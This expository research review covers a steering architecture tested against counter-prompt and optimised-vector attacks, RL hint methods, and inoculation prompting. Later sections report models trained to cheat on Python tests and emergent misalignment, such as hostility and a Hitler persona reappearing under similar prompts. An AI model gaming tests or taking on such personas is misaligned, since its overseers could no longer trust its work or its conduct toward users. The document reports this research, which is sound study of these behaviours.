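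The researchers choose negative units differently where they have spliced two documents together to make the preceding text less informative. Suppose a page about kitchen knives continues with a passage about mortgages. The positive units would describe lending, and the negative units would be ones that the original continuation should have activated, such as units for cooking. The signal then indicates both the new subject and the expected subject it replaces. By the mutual-information argument, this strengthens the model's incentive to use the signal.

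### An encoder that the text cannot change

Mancelle has an encoder, which processes the positive and negative units, and a decoder, which writes the text. Each has 27 layers, and together they have about 3 billion parameters. Every decoder layer has an extra attention step, called cross-attention, in which the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the encoder. Each segment can attend only to its own units. Nothing flows back from the decoder to the encoder, so the text can't change what the encoder computes from a given signal.

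A separate input channel protects the steering signal's content but doesn't guarantee its influence on the output, because the text still supplies the attention queries and the decoder combines the result with the rest of its context.

Someone who asks an ordinary question supplies no units, so the model has to provide them itself. An additional output layer, the prediction head, learns to predict the next segment's units from the text so far. Its loss counts for a tenth as much as the usual one:

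$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{units}}$$

When the model writes without steering, the program feeds the units with the highest predictions back into the encoder as positive and those with the lowest as negative. The text can therefore affect the signal indirectly. To steer, the program blends the predicted units with the requested ones, on a strength scale from 0 to 6. At 6, the requested concept alone determines the reply's units, so the text can no longer affect the signal this way. Castillo and colleagues ran all their attacks on Mancelle-3B at this setting, so the results provide little evidence about how robust weaker steering is.

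A user can specify the concept by supplying example replies with and without it, from which the program computes the difference in units. Alternatively, the user can describe the concept in a sentence, which a small trained network translates into units.

The researchers then fine-tuned the pretrained model on 1.25 million conversations. About 29 percent of these had steered replies, which GPT-4.1-mini wrote around a concept unrelated to the question. Each steered reply had to include the concept from the first sentence without naming it, and any correct answer had to stay the same. The researchers discarded 12 percent of the steered replies because the answer had changed. They preferred GPT-4.1-mini to the newer GPT-5.6 Luna because its replies to the same question differed more when the concept changed. Two such replies shared 18.5 percent of their strongest features, compared with 28 percent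 for Luna.

In conversations, the signal changes about every two sentences, so unlike a learned prefix, it doesn't recede as the reply grows. This should help with long texts, but the tested replies were at most 128 tokens long.

### How AxBench scores steering

To measure control, Castillo and colleagues used a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. It pairs concepts, such as terms related to loans and mortgages, with unrelated requests. A reply has to fulfil the request and work in the concept. A judge model gives it 0, 1 or 2 points each for the concept ($c$), for relevance to the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

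$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A reply that scores 2 on every scale gets an overall score of 2, and one that scores 1 on one scale and 2 on the others gets 1.5. If any score is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't succeed by filling a reply with keywords.

Wu and colleagues compared ways of steering two Gemma 2 models. Stating the concept in the prompt worked best, with an average score of 0.89. Other methods add a steering vector to the model's activations as it generates text. A vector computed from the average difference between texts with and without the concept scored 0.24, and features from a sparse autoencoder scored 0.17. Jørgensen and Hansen later labelled the autoencoder features more carefully and chose a separate strength for each. Their results were close to those of fine-tuning, though prompting was still better. Poor labels therefore seem to explain part of the autoencoder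 features' low score.

In Mancelle, such features describe the training text, so the model learns to respond to them throughout pretraining. In AxBench, a program instead shifts an already trained model's activations in a feature's direction.

In their own tests, Castillo and colleagues reported the three scores separately and used GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. People who rated 150 replies gave the same concept score as the judge 60 percent of the time and agreed with one another 54 percent of the time, so the scores are noisy, but the judge is about as consistent as a person. Unsteered replies scored just under 0.3 for the concept.

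### Steering without an attack

The main comparison is with Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size trained on 300 billion tokens, while Mancelle was trained on about 500 billion. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on their ordinary conversations and then, in two further versions, on the steered ones. One of these received each concept as an instruction in the prompt, and the other received a list of Mancelle's units with a level for each, in the style of SteerLM. Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B are much more capable models, trained on over 10 trillion tokens.

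| Model and method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, concept from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle-3B, concept from a description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia, prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia tuned on steered replies, prompt | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Pythia tuned on steered replies, list of units | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
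| SmolLM3-3B, prompt | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 |

Strong steering does not require a separate channel. Fine-tuning on the steered replies more than tripled Pythia's score and put it well ahead of Mancelle. Castillo and colleagues point out that the comparison favours this version of Pythia, because it received concepts in the same form during training and testing, whereas Mancelle's training signals came from the replies.

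Mancelle's strength setting also works unevenly. The concept score using examples was only 0.37 at strength 3, then rose to 1.00 at 5 and 1.31 at 6. Text quality, measured as the harmonic mean of the other two scores, fell only from 1.30 at strength 3 to 1.19 at strength 6.

One request was to explain why Kobe beef is so expensive, with loans and mortgages as the concept. When Mancelle was given a description of the concept and full strength, its answer was that the cost is "as hefty as the balance on a high-interest corporate loan" and that the beef typically comes from Argentina, although Kobe is in Japan. A similar mistake about the beef appeared at strength 1, so steering probably didn't cause it. AxBench's scores wouldn't reflect the error in either case, because the instruction score measures relevance, not accuracy.

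Reversing the signal steers the model away from a concept, and this reduced fluency less with Mancelle than with the other methods. Describing the absence of a concept in words made the concept more prominent, much as telling a model not to be toxic increased toxicity in the tests by Pei and colleagues.

### Text that tries to undo the steering

An attacker adds material to the request to remove the concept from the reply while keeping the reply fluent. Castillo and colleagues tried searching automatically for counter-prompts, training a model by reinforcement learning to write them, and using optimised vectors in place of words. The last requires access to the model's internal calculations. For the trained attacker, the table includes only concepts that the method had clearly steered before the attack.

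| Model and method | Concept score before and after the search | Share kept | Concepts removed by the trained attacker | Share kept against optimised vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, examples | 1.33 → 1.23 | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| Mancelle-3B, description | 1.16 → 1.02 | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81% |
| Pythia tuned on steered replies, prompt | 1.66 → 1.41 | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33% |
| Pythia tuned on steered replies, list of units | 1.26 → 0.92 | 73% | 11 of 33 | 36% |
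| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt | 1.24 → 0.32 | 26% | 37 of 39 | 45% |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompt | 1.22 → 0.24 | 19% | 36 of 38 | 34% |

For Qwen and SmolLM3, the search removed practically all of the steering, since their final scores are about what an unsteered reply gets. But I don't think the gap between 92 and 26 percent measures what the separate channel adds.

The search produces instructions, so a model that follows instructions well will tend to follow those too. Mancelle is a weaker model, and some of its resistance may come from failing to act on the added text. Castillo and colleagues suspect the same of their smallest models, which all resisted the search about equally. The tuned Pythia, which is closer to Mancelle in general ability, kept 85 percent and still scored higher than Mancelle afterwards.

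The optimised vectors provide better evidence for the design because they don't depend on the model understanding a request. They lowered the score of the prompted version of the tuned Pythia from 1.66 to 0.56, but lowered the score of Mancelle, steered with examples, only from 1.30 to 1.06. The trained attacker also removed far more concepts from Pythia than from Mancelle, though it reduced Mancelle's instruction score from 1.80 to 1.67 even when the concept stayed.

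Mancelle loses this advantage when an attacker can set its internal vectors directly. Each of its tokens has 14 additional vectors that enter deeper layers, an input the other models lack. In the main test, the researchers derived these vectors from the token's ordinary vector. When they optimized all of them freely in the attack, the concept score fell from 1.33 to 0.38. The attack needed vectors unlike those of any real token, so typed text probably can't reproduce it, but someone with a copy of the model could.

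Subtracting a concept's direction from the activations also worked. With fluency at no less than 80 percent of its original level, this lowered Mancelle's concept score by up to 39 percent, compared with 11 percent for prompted Qwen and 16 percent for prompted SmolLM3.

### A matched model without the channel

Pythia and Mancelle were pretrained on different data, so Castillo and colleagues also trained two smaller models on the same text: Mancelle-400M, with 412 million parameters, and an ordinary model with 399 million. Mancelle-400M reached a concept score of 1.51. The ordinary model scored 0.76 with a prompt and 0.93 when the researchers fine-tuned a small set of added weights for each concept. A steering vector brought it to 1.43, but the text was no longer fluent. After the attacks on the input, the two models kept similar shares of their original scores, but Mancelle-400M still scored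 between 1.25 and 1.50, and the ordinary model at most 0.83.

This shows that the whole method works better than ordinary training followed by the usual ways of steering, but not how much the separate channel contributes, because the ordinary model had no steering signal at all during pretraining. A fairer test would pretrain a model with the same units placed in its text as control codes, but Castillo and colleagues don't report one. They also didn't fine-tune the small model with concepts in its prompts, the step that had made Pythia's steering so strong.

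### What the channel costs

Mancelle-3B averaged 0.317 on several ability tests, adjusted so that guessing scores zero, and the fine-tuned Pythia averaged 0.338. Castillo and colleagues attribute the difference to repeated data, since Mancelle went through the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. Repetition can't fully explain it, because the two smaller models were trained on the same text as each other and their gap was wider, at 0.154 against 0.221. The channel, or the model's reliance on its own predicted units, may reduce general ability.

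Because the model trained on the same data repeatedly, the researchers could reuse the labels on every pass, and extracting the features took 5 to 10 percent of the computing budget. For a dataset used only once, they estimate that labelling would need about half as much computation as pretraining. Large developers prefer fresh text where they can get it, so the extra computation would matter more to them than it did in training this 3-billion-parameter model.

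## Partial solutions as hints in reinforcement learning

A keyword hint works only if the user supplies it each time the model writes. Developers also use hints only during training, to help a model learn from problems that are too hard for it. Such a hint is part of a correct solution, and the goal is for the model to solve problems without one.

### Why learning stalls when every attempt fails

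Mathematics problems suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the final answer. The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, and attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common method called GRPO, training then compares each attempt with the average of its group of $n$:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

This number, the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the attempt's probability. (Many versions also divide it by the spread of the rewards.) If one attempt in eight is right, its advantage is 0.875 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.125. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

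Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, give the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers. For a success rate of $p$ per attempt, it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n - p^n$$

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that eight attempts include right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 0.03 | 22% |
| 0.2 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 0.99 | 8% |

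At a success rate of 0.001, the model needs 1,000 attempts on average to get one right answer. If a partial solution raises the rate to 0.2, the model can learn from five groups in six. The last row shows that a hint can also reveal too much, because a group in which every attempt succeeds, like one in which every attempt fails, has no differences to learn from.

Giving a model half of a solution can greatly reduce the number of attempts it needs. Suppose a solution has two halves and the model gets each right 3.2 percent of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, but about once in 31 when given the first half. *QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses this square-root relation to explain the saving.

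How much training data is wasted depends on the model. Liao and colleagues found that with ordinary GRPO, the small model Llama-3.2-3B never wrote a correct solution to 40 percent of its training problems, compared with 1.3 percent of the same problems for the stronger Qwen3-4B.

### POPE: openings of human solutions

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) first tried to make more of the hard problems solvable without hints. They rewarded the model for more varied text and, separately, for getting at least one attempt in a group right, but neither reward worked. Their own method uses solutions written by people.

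They chose problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. For each one, they cut the human solution at evenly spaced points and kept the shortest opening from which the model reached a correct answer at least once. If no opening worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. They added the opening to the model's input, with an instruction to study it and continue from where it stops. They trained the model on each hard problem both with and without its opening, in equal proportions.

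In each round of training, the model writes eight attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and GRPO updates the model. Write $h$ for the supplied opening and $y$ for the text the model adds. Leaving out a limit on the size of each update, the gradient for one attempt is

$$A \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, h, y_{<t})$$

The sum covers only the tokens the model wrote. The opening affects their probabilities, but the model is not trained to write the opening.

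The table gives accuracy without hints. The first two columns cover the hard training problems, and the last two cover AIME and HMMT competition problems, with one attempt per problem.

| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Copying full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
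| Copying the opening and a correct completion by the model | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 30.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| The same with hints (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| The same with hints (POPE) | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

When the model trained only on hard problems, hints raised accuracy by just 2 points with one attempt per problem, but by almost 10 points with 16 attempts. Hints helped much more when the training set also contained easy problems. Reinforcement learning tends to improve what the model can already do, which can hold back progress on other problems. Adding 1,000 easy problems cut accuracy on the hard ones from 13.6 to 2.2 percent without hints, but training on the same mixture with hints gave 14.0 percent.

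The benefit on new problems is less certain. When easy problems were included, hints made no difference on AIME, and the 3.4-point gain on HMMT is about one problem in 30.

### PrefixRL: openings of the model's own solutions

PrefixRL, the method in *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses solutions sampled from a model, so it doesn't need human ones. The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B to write out its reasoning, then chose 1,000 problems that it failed in all 512 attempts. They kept sampling until it had solved each problem once. They then cut each correct solution at three random points between 40 and 80 percent of its length and added the resulting openings to the problems. This gave them 3,000 problems with partial solutions to train on, alongside the 1,000 originals.

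PrefixRL puts the opening of a solution at the start of the model's reply, as prefilling does, so it is a literal prefix. POPE puts the opening in the request, with an instruction to build on it. Setlur and colleagues also exclude the supplied tokens from the gradient. They use a simpler algorithm related to GRPO, with the same advantage formula and again eight attempts per problem.

The strongest alternative tested against PrefixRL fine-tuned the model on the same correct solutions, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. With equal computation, PrefixRL's accuracy on the original training problems was more than 45 percentage points higher. It matched the alternative's accuracy with about half the computation, even counting the computation used to find the solutions. For Qwen3-4B, the accuracy advantage was 30 points. On AIME 2025, the Llama model reached 61.3 percent accuracy in one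 attempt, 12 points above the alternative.

Two other baselines also did worse than PrefixRL. They included the known solutions among the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, so the model trained on the solutions' tokens. These tokens can be extremely unlikely under the current model, and Setlur and colleagues saw erratic updates when they trained on them. PrefixRL avoids this problem by using the tokens only as context.

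### Partial solutions in the question

In QuestA, Li and colleagues add part of the solution to the question under the heading "Hint: Partial Solution". In one problem, the model must find all possible values of $f(1000)$, where $f$ is a function on the positive integers that satisfies a given equation. The hint gives two facts: applying $f$ twice returns the original number, and $f$ leaves odd numbers unchanged. The model still has to work out what this implies for $f(1000)$.

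The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Li and colleagues supplied the first half for 100 training steps, then only the first quarter for 1,900 more. They trained Nemotron-1.5B this way and tested it without hints:

| Training | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.5% | 31.6% | 53.1% |
| Half of the solution throughout | 59.4% | 39.2% | 60.3% |
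| Half, then a quarter | 62.3% | 41.7% | 63.3% |

Shortening the hints added 3 points on average. Training afterwards on unhinted problems produced no further gain, which suggests that the model had already carried over most of what it could learn this way. The table doesn't separate the effect of hints from that of extra training, but in another comparison, a model trained on hard problems without hints improved much more slowly.

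*StepHint* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) splits a correct chain of reasoning into steps and gives the model hints of several lengths at once. A hint that is too short for one problem may be too long for another, so using a range of lengths makes it more likely that at least one is useful. The method is also meant to keep a single late mistake from penalizing the correct steps before it. With a 0-or-1 reward, a solution with nine correct steps and one mistake earns 0, and training makes all ten steps less likely. StepHint outperformed competing methods on six mathematics benchmarks and two from other fields.

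### Hints that the model writes itself

In SAGE, the method of Liao and colleagues, the model reads a reference solution and writes a short plan from it. It then attempts the problem with the plan as a hint, but without the solution. Hints have three levels of detail. The model first tries each problem without a hint, and SAGE adds a hint or moves to a more detailed one only if every attempt in the group fails.

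These are average scores on six mathematics tests without hints:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with hints from GPT-5.2 | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8 | 21.9 | 21.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8 | 41.1 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.8 | 68.7 | 68.5 | 70.0 |

SAGE's gains over GRPO are small, and its training took 2.3 times as long. A faster version, which chooses the hints' level of detail based on the model's results in the previous pass through the data, took 1.2 times as long as GRPO and scored between GRPO and SAGE.

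GPT-5.2 is far more capable than these models, but its hints didn't help on average. That comparison also involved a different training method. In a separate test of hints from several sources on 4,500 very hard problems, plans that the model rewrote during training worked better than plans it had written beforehand or plans by GPT-5. At the middle level of detail, rewriting raised the average from 55.4 to 58.3. A plan that helps at the start may give away too much once the model has improved.

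*HiPO* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes hints from the model's own correct attempts instead of a reference solution. When fewer than half of the attempts in a group are correct, the model continues from the first 5 to 45 percent of a correct one. This raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 5.0 points over GRPO. But the method requires at least one correct attempt in the group. At a success rate of 0.001, it could make a hint for only 0.8 percent of groups of eight, so it mainly helps with problems the model already solves occasionally. PrefixRL can use rarer successes because it runs a long search before training.

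### Does the skill carry over?

Training on hinted attempts updates $p(y \mid x, h)$, but the goal is to improve $p(y \mid x)$. The same network computes both, so training one can change the other, but the loss doesn't ensure that it will. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a model trained only on pages labelled with their web addresses did much worse when the addresses were missing.

POPE's main results don't isolate transfer from hinted to unhinted problems, because half of its hard training problems have no hint. Setlur and colleagues ran a cleaner test, training only on problems that came with the opening of a solution and testing with openings of every length, including none. Accuracy rose first near the lengths used in training, then for shorter openings, and eventually for problems with no opening.

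They also prove that openings can make an otherwise hopeless search manageable. Their example resembles guessing a 20-digit binary password when the only feedback is whether the whole password is right. A random guess succeeds about once in a million attempts. Given the first 19 digits, the model can quickly learn the last one, and can then learn the 19th from an opening of 18 digits. This argument requires openings of many lengths, down to the shortest. In the main experiment, every opening covered at least 40 percent of a solution, so learning backwards step by step can't fully explain why the model improved when given no opening.

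To explain this, Setlur and colleagues examined how the model approached two hard problems. They trained it to continue from openings of one solution per problem and counted words that indicate a strategy. For one problem, about 90 percent of the model's continuations initially mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, as did many of the openings. During training, that share fell, while the share mentioning a theorem by Dirichlet rose from below 2 percent. The same shifts appeared early in the model's replies to the problem without an opening, a version it had never trained on.

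So the model wasn't simply learning to reproduce the supplied text. The shifts also count against a simple version of stitching, in which the model only becomes better at finishing solutions and benefits when it happens to reach a familiar halfway point. Stitching of this kind would not change how the model begins a solution. But the evidence covers only two problems, and the model may mention a theorem without using it.

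Qu and colleagues propose a broader version of stitching. A model that receives half a solution often restates earlier steps, checks them or starts again. This text resembles the beginning of an unaided attempt, and training reinforces it if the answer is right. To test this, they instructed the model not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to the supplied part. With this instruction, the model solved more problems with hints and fewer without them, as the explanation predicts. The instruction may have changed other things about the solutions, but this is the most direct test of the mechanism. Setlur and colleagues suggest a similar role for backtracking, so the two teams disagree less than their views on stitching suggest.

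A model may do better on the training problems without hints simply because it has memorized the answers. In PrefixRL's main experiment, each problem appeared about 50 times in total across its four versions, and many answers are short numbers. I suspect memorization explains some of the gain on training problems. It can't explain better results on new competition problems, so these are stronger evidence of a skill that carries over.

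### When it carries over poorly

Training on very long openings prepares a model poorly for solving problems without one. When Setlur and colleagues used only openings that stopped near the end of a solution, accuracy without openings improved slowly, with measurable gains after 800 steps. When they trained Llama on long openings from Qwen, the gains were limited even after 800 steps. Using a wider range of lengths made Qwen's openings useful, and in the main experiment they worked about as well for Llama as its own.

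In the other direction, the openings of Llama's solutions helped Qwen less. Setlur and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's solutions are less likely to contain a step that reveals a good strategy. Collecting them also takes more compute, because Llama needs more attempts to solve each problem.

The hint also has to be relevant. In another experiment, the researchers showed the model a different problem with its full solution before asking it to solve the target problem. One pair combined a problem about scheduling games between 30 teams with one about friendships among 300 people. Both concern how many links each member of a network can have. Training on the scheduling problem with the friendship problem as context raised success within four attempts to 63 percent on the scheduling problem and 60 percent on the friendship problem. Ordinary training on the scheduling problem alone reached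 18 percent on that problem. The extra context gave no advantage when the pair included an unrelated geometry problem.

The 60 percent figure warrants some caution because the answer to the friendship problem was in the context throughout training. The model barely became more likely to write the supplied solution, which is evidence against it copying the whole text, but it could still have learned the answer.

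Qu and colleagues expect that hints may not be enough for problems that require knowledge the model lacks, and that the model may have to train on the solution text itself. Their results and those of SAGE, PrefixRL and QuestA all come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the benefit of hints for much larger models remains to be tested.

Developers can try to teach a model to work without hints by having it write a solution with a hint and then training it to produce that solution with the hint removed. Liao and colleagues tested this in SAGE, and the average score fell from 59.2 to 56.5. A solution the model wrote with a hint may be very unlikely without it, which causes a similar problem to training on someone else's solution.

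### Success here would be leakage elsewhere

If a hint's benefit transfers completely, the model does equally well with and without the hint. A control code with that property would be useless: if training on "Rating: 4.0" made every review read like a four-star one, adding the code would make no difference. In steering, such transfer is leakage, and developers try to prevent it.

Shared parameters can produce both results, so the difference probably depends largely on the training data. A mathematics problem has the same correct answer with or without a hint, so the reward does not train the model to behave differently in the two cases. Training on reviews labelled with one star and five stars does teach the model to behave differently depending on the label, because ignoring the label would make its predictions worse for both kinds of review. A developer who trains on only one label, without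 contrasting texts, has less reason to expect the behaviour to appear only with that label.

The instruction that stopped POPE's model from restating its hints widened the gap between hinted and unhinted performance. Qu and colleagues wanted to close that gap, but someone developing a control code needs one.

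## Training with a condition that is removed at use

A gap between a model's behaviour with and without a signal can be useful even if nobody intends to supply the signal when the model is used. Fine-tuning data often teach a useful skill together with an unwanted habit, such as cheating on tests when writing Python code. In October 2025, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently proposed the same remedy, inoculation prompting, in two papers with that title. They added an instruction requesting the unwanted habit to the training examples, fine-tuned as usual, and left the instruction out when they used the model.

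### Spanish in capital letters

Tan and colleagues had a model rewrite the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capitals. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 replied in capitalised Spanish even to requests unrelated to mathematics. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example, and removed that sentence for the test. This time the model replied in English, often in capitals, although no training example had an English reply.

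They repeated the experiment with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and tested it under two neutral instructions. The table gives the share of replies with only one of the two traits:

| Trait requested in training | Test instruction | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "You are a helpful assistant." | 1% | 3% |
| None | The same, plus "Be concise." | 2% | 0% |
| Spanish | "You are a helpful assistant." | 35% | 4% |
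| Spanish | The same, plus "Be concise." | 75% | 0% |
| Capitals | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0% | 100% |
| Capitals | The same, plus "Be concise." | 0% | 96% |

Requesting capitals in training worked almost perfectly. Requesting Spanish worked less reliably, and adding "Be concise" at test time more than doubled the share of capitalised English.

### Conditional training in reverse

Inoculation prompting is conditional training in which the control code $c$ names an unwanted behavior and is removed at use. Training fits $p(y \mid x, c)$, but the developer uses $p(y \mid x)$. If every training example includes the code, there is no signal dropout, and the loss never directly measures how the model behaves without it.

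Labelling bad text in pretraining has a similar aim, but developers have to sort the text first. Wichers and colleagues need only an instruction describing the unwanted behaviour, which they can attach to every example. However, they have to know about the behaviour before training. The model also has to rely on its earlier training to interpret the instruction, because the data contain no examples without it for comparison.

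When reinforcement learning uses partial solutions as hints, researchers hope that everything the model learns will carry over once the hint is removed, whereas here only the wanted trait should carry over. The wanted and unwanted traits appear in the same replies under the same instruction, so the separation has to come from what the instruction means.

### Cheating on tests and wider misbehaviour

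Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B, a base model, on Python problems that each came with one visible test. Every training answer simply returned the value the test expected. One of the inoculation instructions asked for code that would pass this test but fail on any other input. To detect cheating, the researchers also ran the trained model's code on two hidden tests.

Inoculation reduced cheating and increased the share of correct solutions. With two of the four instructions, the model solved more problems than before fine-tuning, despite having trained only on cheats. The researchers think it still learned from the cheats to follow instructions and write valid Python. Unrelated instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", worked much worse.

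Tan and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. A model trained to write insecure code may, for example, start to express hostility towards people. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on exploiting flawed scoring rules and on odd tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three datasets caused some emergent misalignment, and adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced it in each case. Models trained on insecure code with this instruction still wrote it.

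*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent with inoculation in its production reinforcement learning. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), Anthropic has since used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Why requesting a habit might prevent it

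Both teams suggest that a model learns little from a reply to which it already gives a high probability. If the model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is $p - 1$. Suppose the next token is a Spanish word with a probability of 0.001 under a neutral instruction and 0.9 under "You always speak in Spanish". The Spanish instruction shrinks the gradient from −0.999 to −0.1, so training pushes the model towards Spanish about a tenth as hard. The instruction doesn't make capital letters any more likely, so the model still has to learn to use them.

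Wichers and colleagues turn this into a rough formula. Write $T_0$ for how often the model shows a trait before training, $T_c$ for how often it does so when given the instruction, and $T^*$ for how often the training data show it. Assume that training brings the rate under the instruction to $T^*$, and that a fraction $k$ of this change carries over to use without the instruction. Then

$$T_{\text{after}} = T_0 + k\,(T^* - T_c)$$

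Suppose $k = 1$ and the trait appears in 5 percent of the model's replies before training and in all the training data. Ordinary training would raise the rate to 100 percent. Training with an instruction that already produces the trait 80 percent of the time should raise it only to 25 percent. In a test of eight traits on GPT-4.1 mini, $k$ was consistently close to 1.

The formula also predicts when inoculation will keep the model from learning a useful trait. If the instruction elicits that trait as well, training does less to teach it. Requesting playful replies during training prevented the model from learning empathy, probably because playful replies also tend to be empathetic. Requesting brief replies barely reduced how much playfulness the model learned.

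As evidence, Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction elicited the unwanted behaviour before training and compared this with how well it inoculated. The correlations were:

| Unwanted behaviour | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tests | Mixtral | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |
| Toxic replies | Qwen 2 7B | 0.69 |
| Rating restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |

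These figures include neutral and unrelated instructions, so they may partly reflect the difference between relevant and irrelevant instructions. They are less useful for predicting which of several relevant instructions will work best. None of the instructions made the Qwen 2 base model cheat before training, yet they still inoculated it. The researchers attribute the lack of cheating to the model's poor instruction following. The model may have learned to follow the instruction early in fine-tuning, but if so, an instruction doesn't have to elicit cheating before training to work.

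Another problem is that chat models may refuse harmful requests. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), instructions often failed to elicit bad advice before training, so the researchers had to try ten rewordings to find a stronger one.

Tan and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by changing what an instruction meant to the model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to reply in German as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob", then fine-tuned it further on German replies. With "You are a helpful assistant" in front of these replies, the model started speaking German as Bob too. With "You are Alice", it continued to speak Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, "You are Alice" no longer prevented German from spreading to Bob. But without that stage, the model had also never learned to speak Spanish as Bob, which makes this last comparison harder to interpret.

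### When the wanted trait depends on the prompt

A model can also learn to show the trained behaviour only when a fixed instruction is present, whatever that instruction means. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, looked for this in seven set-ups. In one, they trained a model on bad medical advice, and an instruction that cast the model as a chess player partly suppressed emergent misalignment, even though it didn't request bad advice.

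Wanted traits can become dependent on the prompt in the same way. Riché and Warncke trained a model on playful French replies with a fixed request for playfulness, and removing the request suppressed both the playfulness and the French. Training with thousands of different wordings of the request, so that the model couldn't rely on one exact phrase, brought back most of the French but only a little of the playfulness.

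In most other set-ups, however, rewording also brought back more of the unwanted trait. For a model trained to exploit scoring rules, rewording removed most of the protection against emergent misalignment. Each result comes from a single training run, and Riché and Warncke couldn't determine how much of inoculation's effect comes from the marker. The marker can't account for the whole effect, since unrelated instructions did much worse than relevant ones in tests by Wichers and colleagues.

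### Similar prompts bring the habit back

The unwanted trait can reappear under instructions that nobody used in training, which is called leakage. Dubiński and colleagues found it in GPT-4.1. Their training data mixed 3,000 harmless examples with 90 that asked for a particular answer format and had answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question asked for that format.

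The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of them called themselves Hitler at most 1 percent of the time, and inoculation failed in one. With the instruction, the rate was close to 100 percent, far above the rate without inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0 to 90 percent, depending on the training run. The behavior returned even with the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters". When the inoculation instruction was instead about well-known people of the 20th century, the behavior returned only with very similarly worded instructions.

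Harmless instructions can have this effect too. After inoculated training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", although the original model did not when given the same instruction.

Leakage was weaker when the training replies were closer to what the model would have produced itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When the model was given the exact training instruction, 21.6 percent of its answers to other questions were misaligned if the training replies came from another model, and 11.6 percent if they came from GPT-4.1. In the second case, instructions similar or opposite to the training instruction had no effect. This fits the idea that a model learns little from replies it was already likely to produce.

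Including reasoning in the training replies also seemed to help. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the misalignment rate under the exact instruction was 18.4 percent with replies written without reasoning and 3.1 percent with replies that included it. When the researchers deleted the reasoning from those replies and kept only the answers, the rate was 6.3 percent. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't require training on the reasoning itself.

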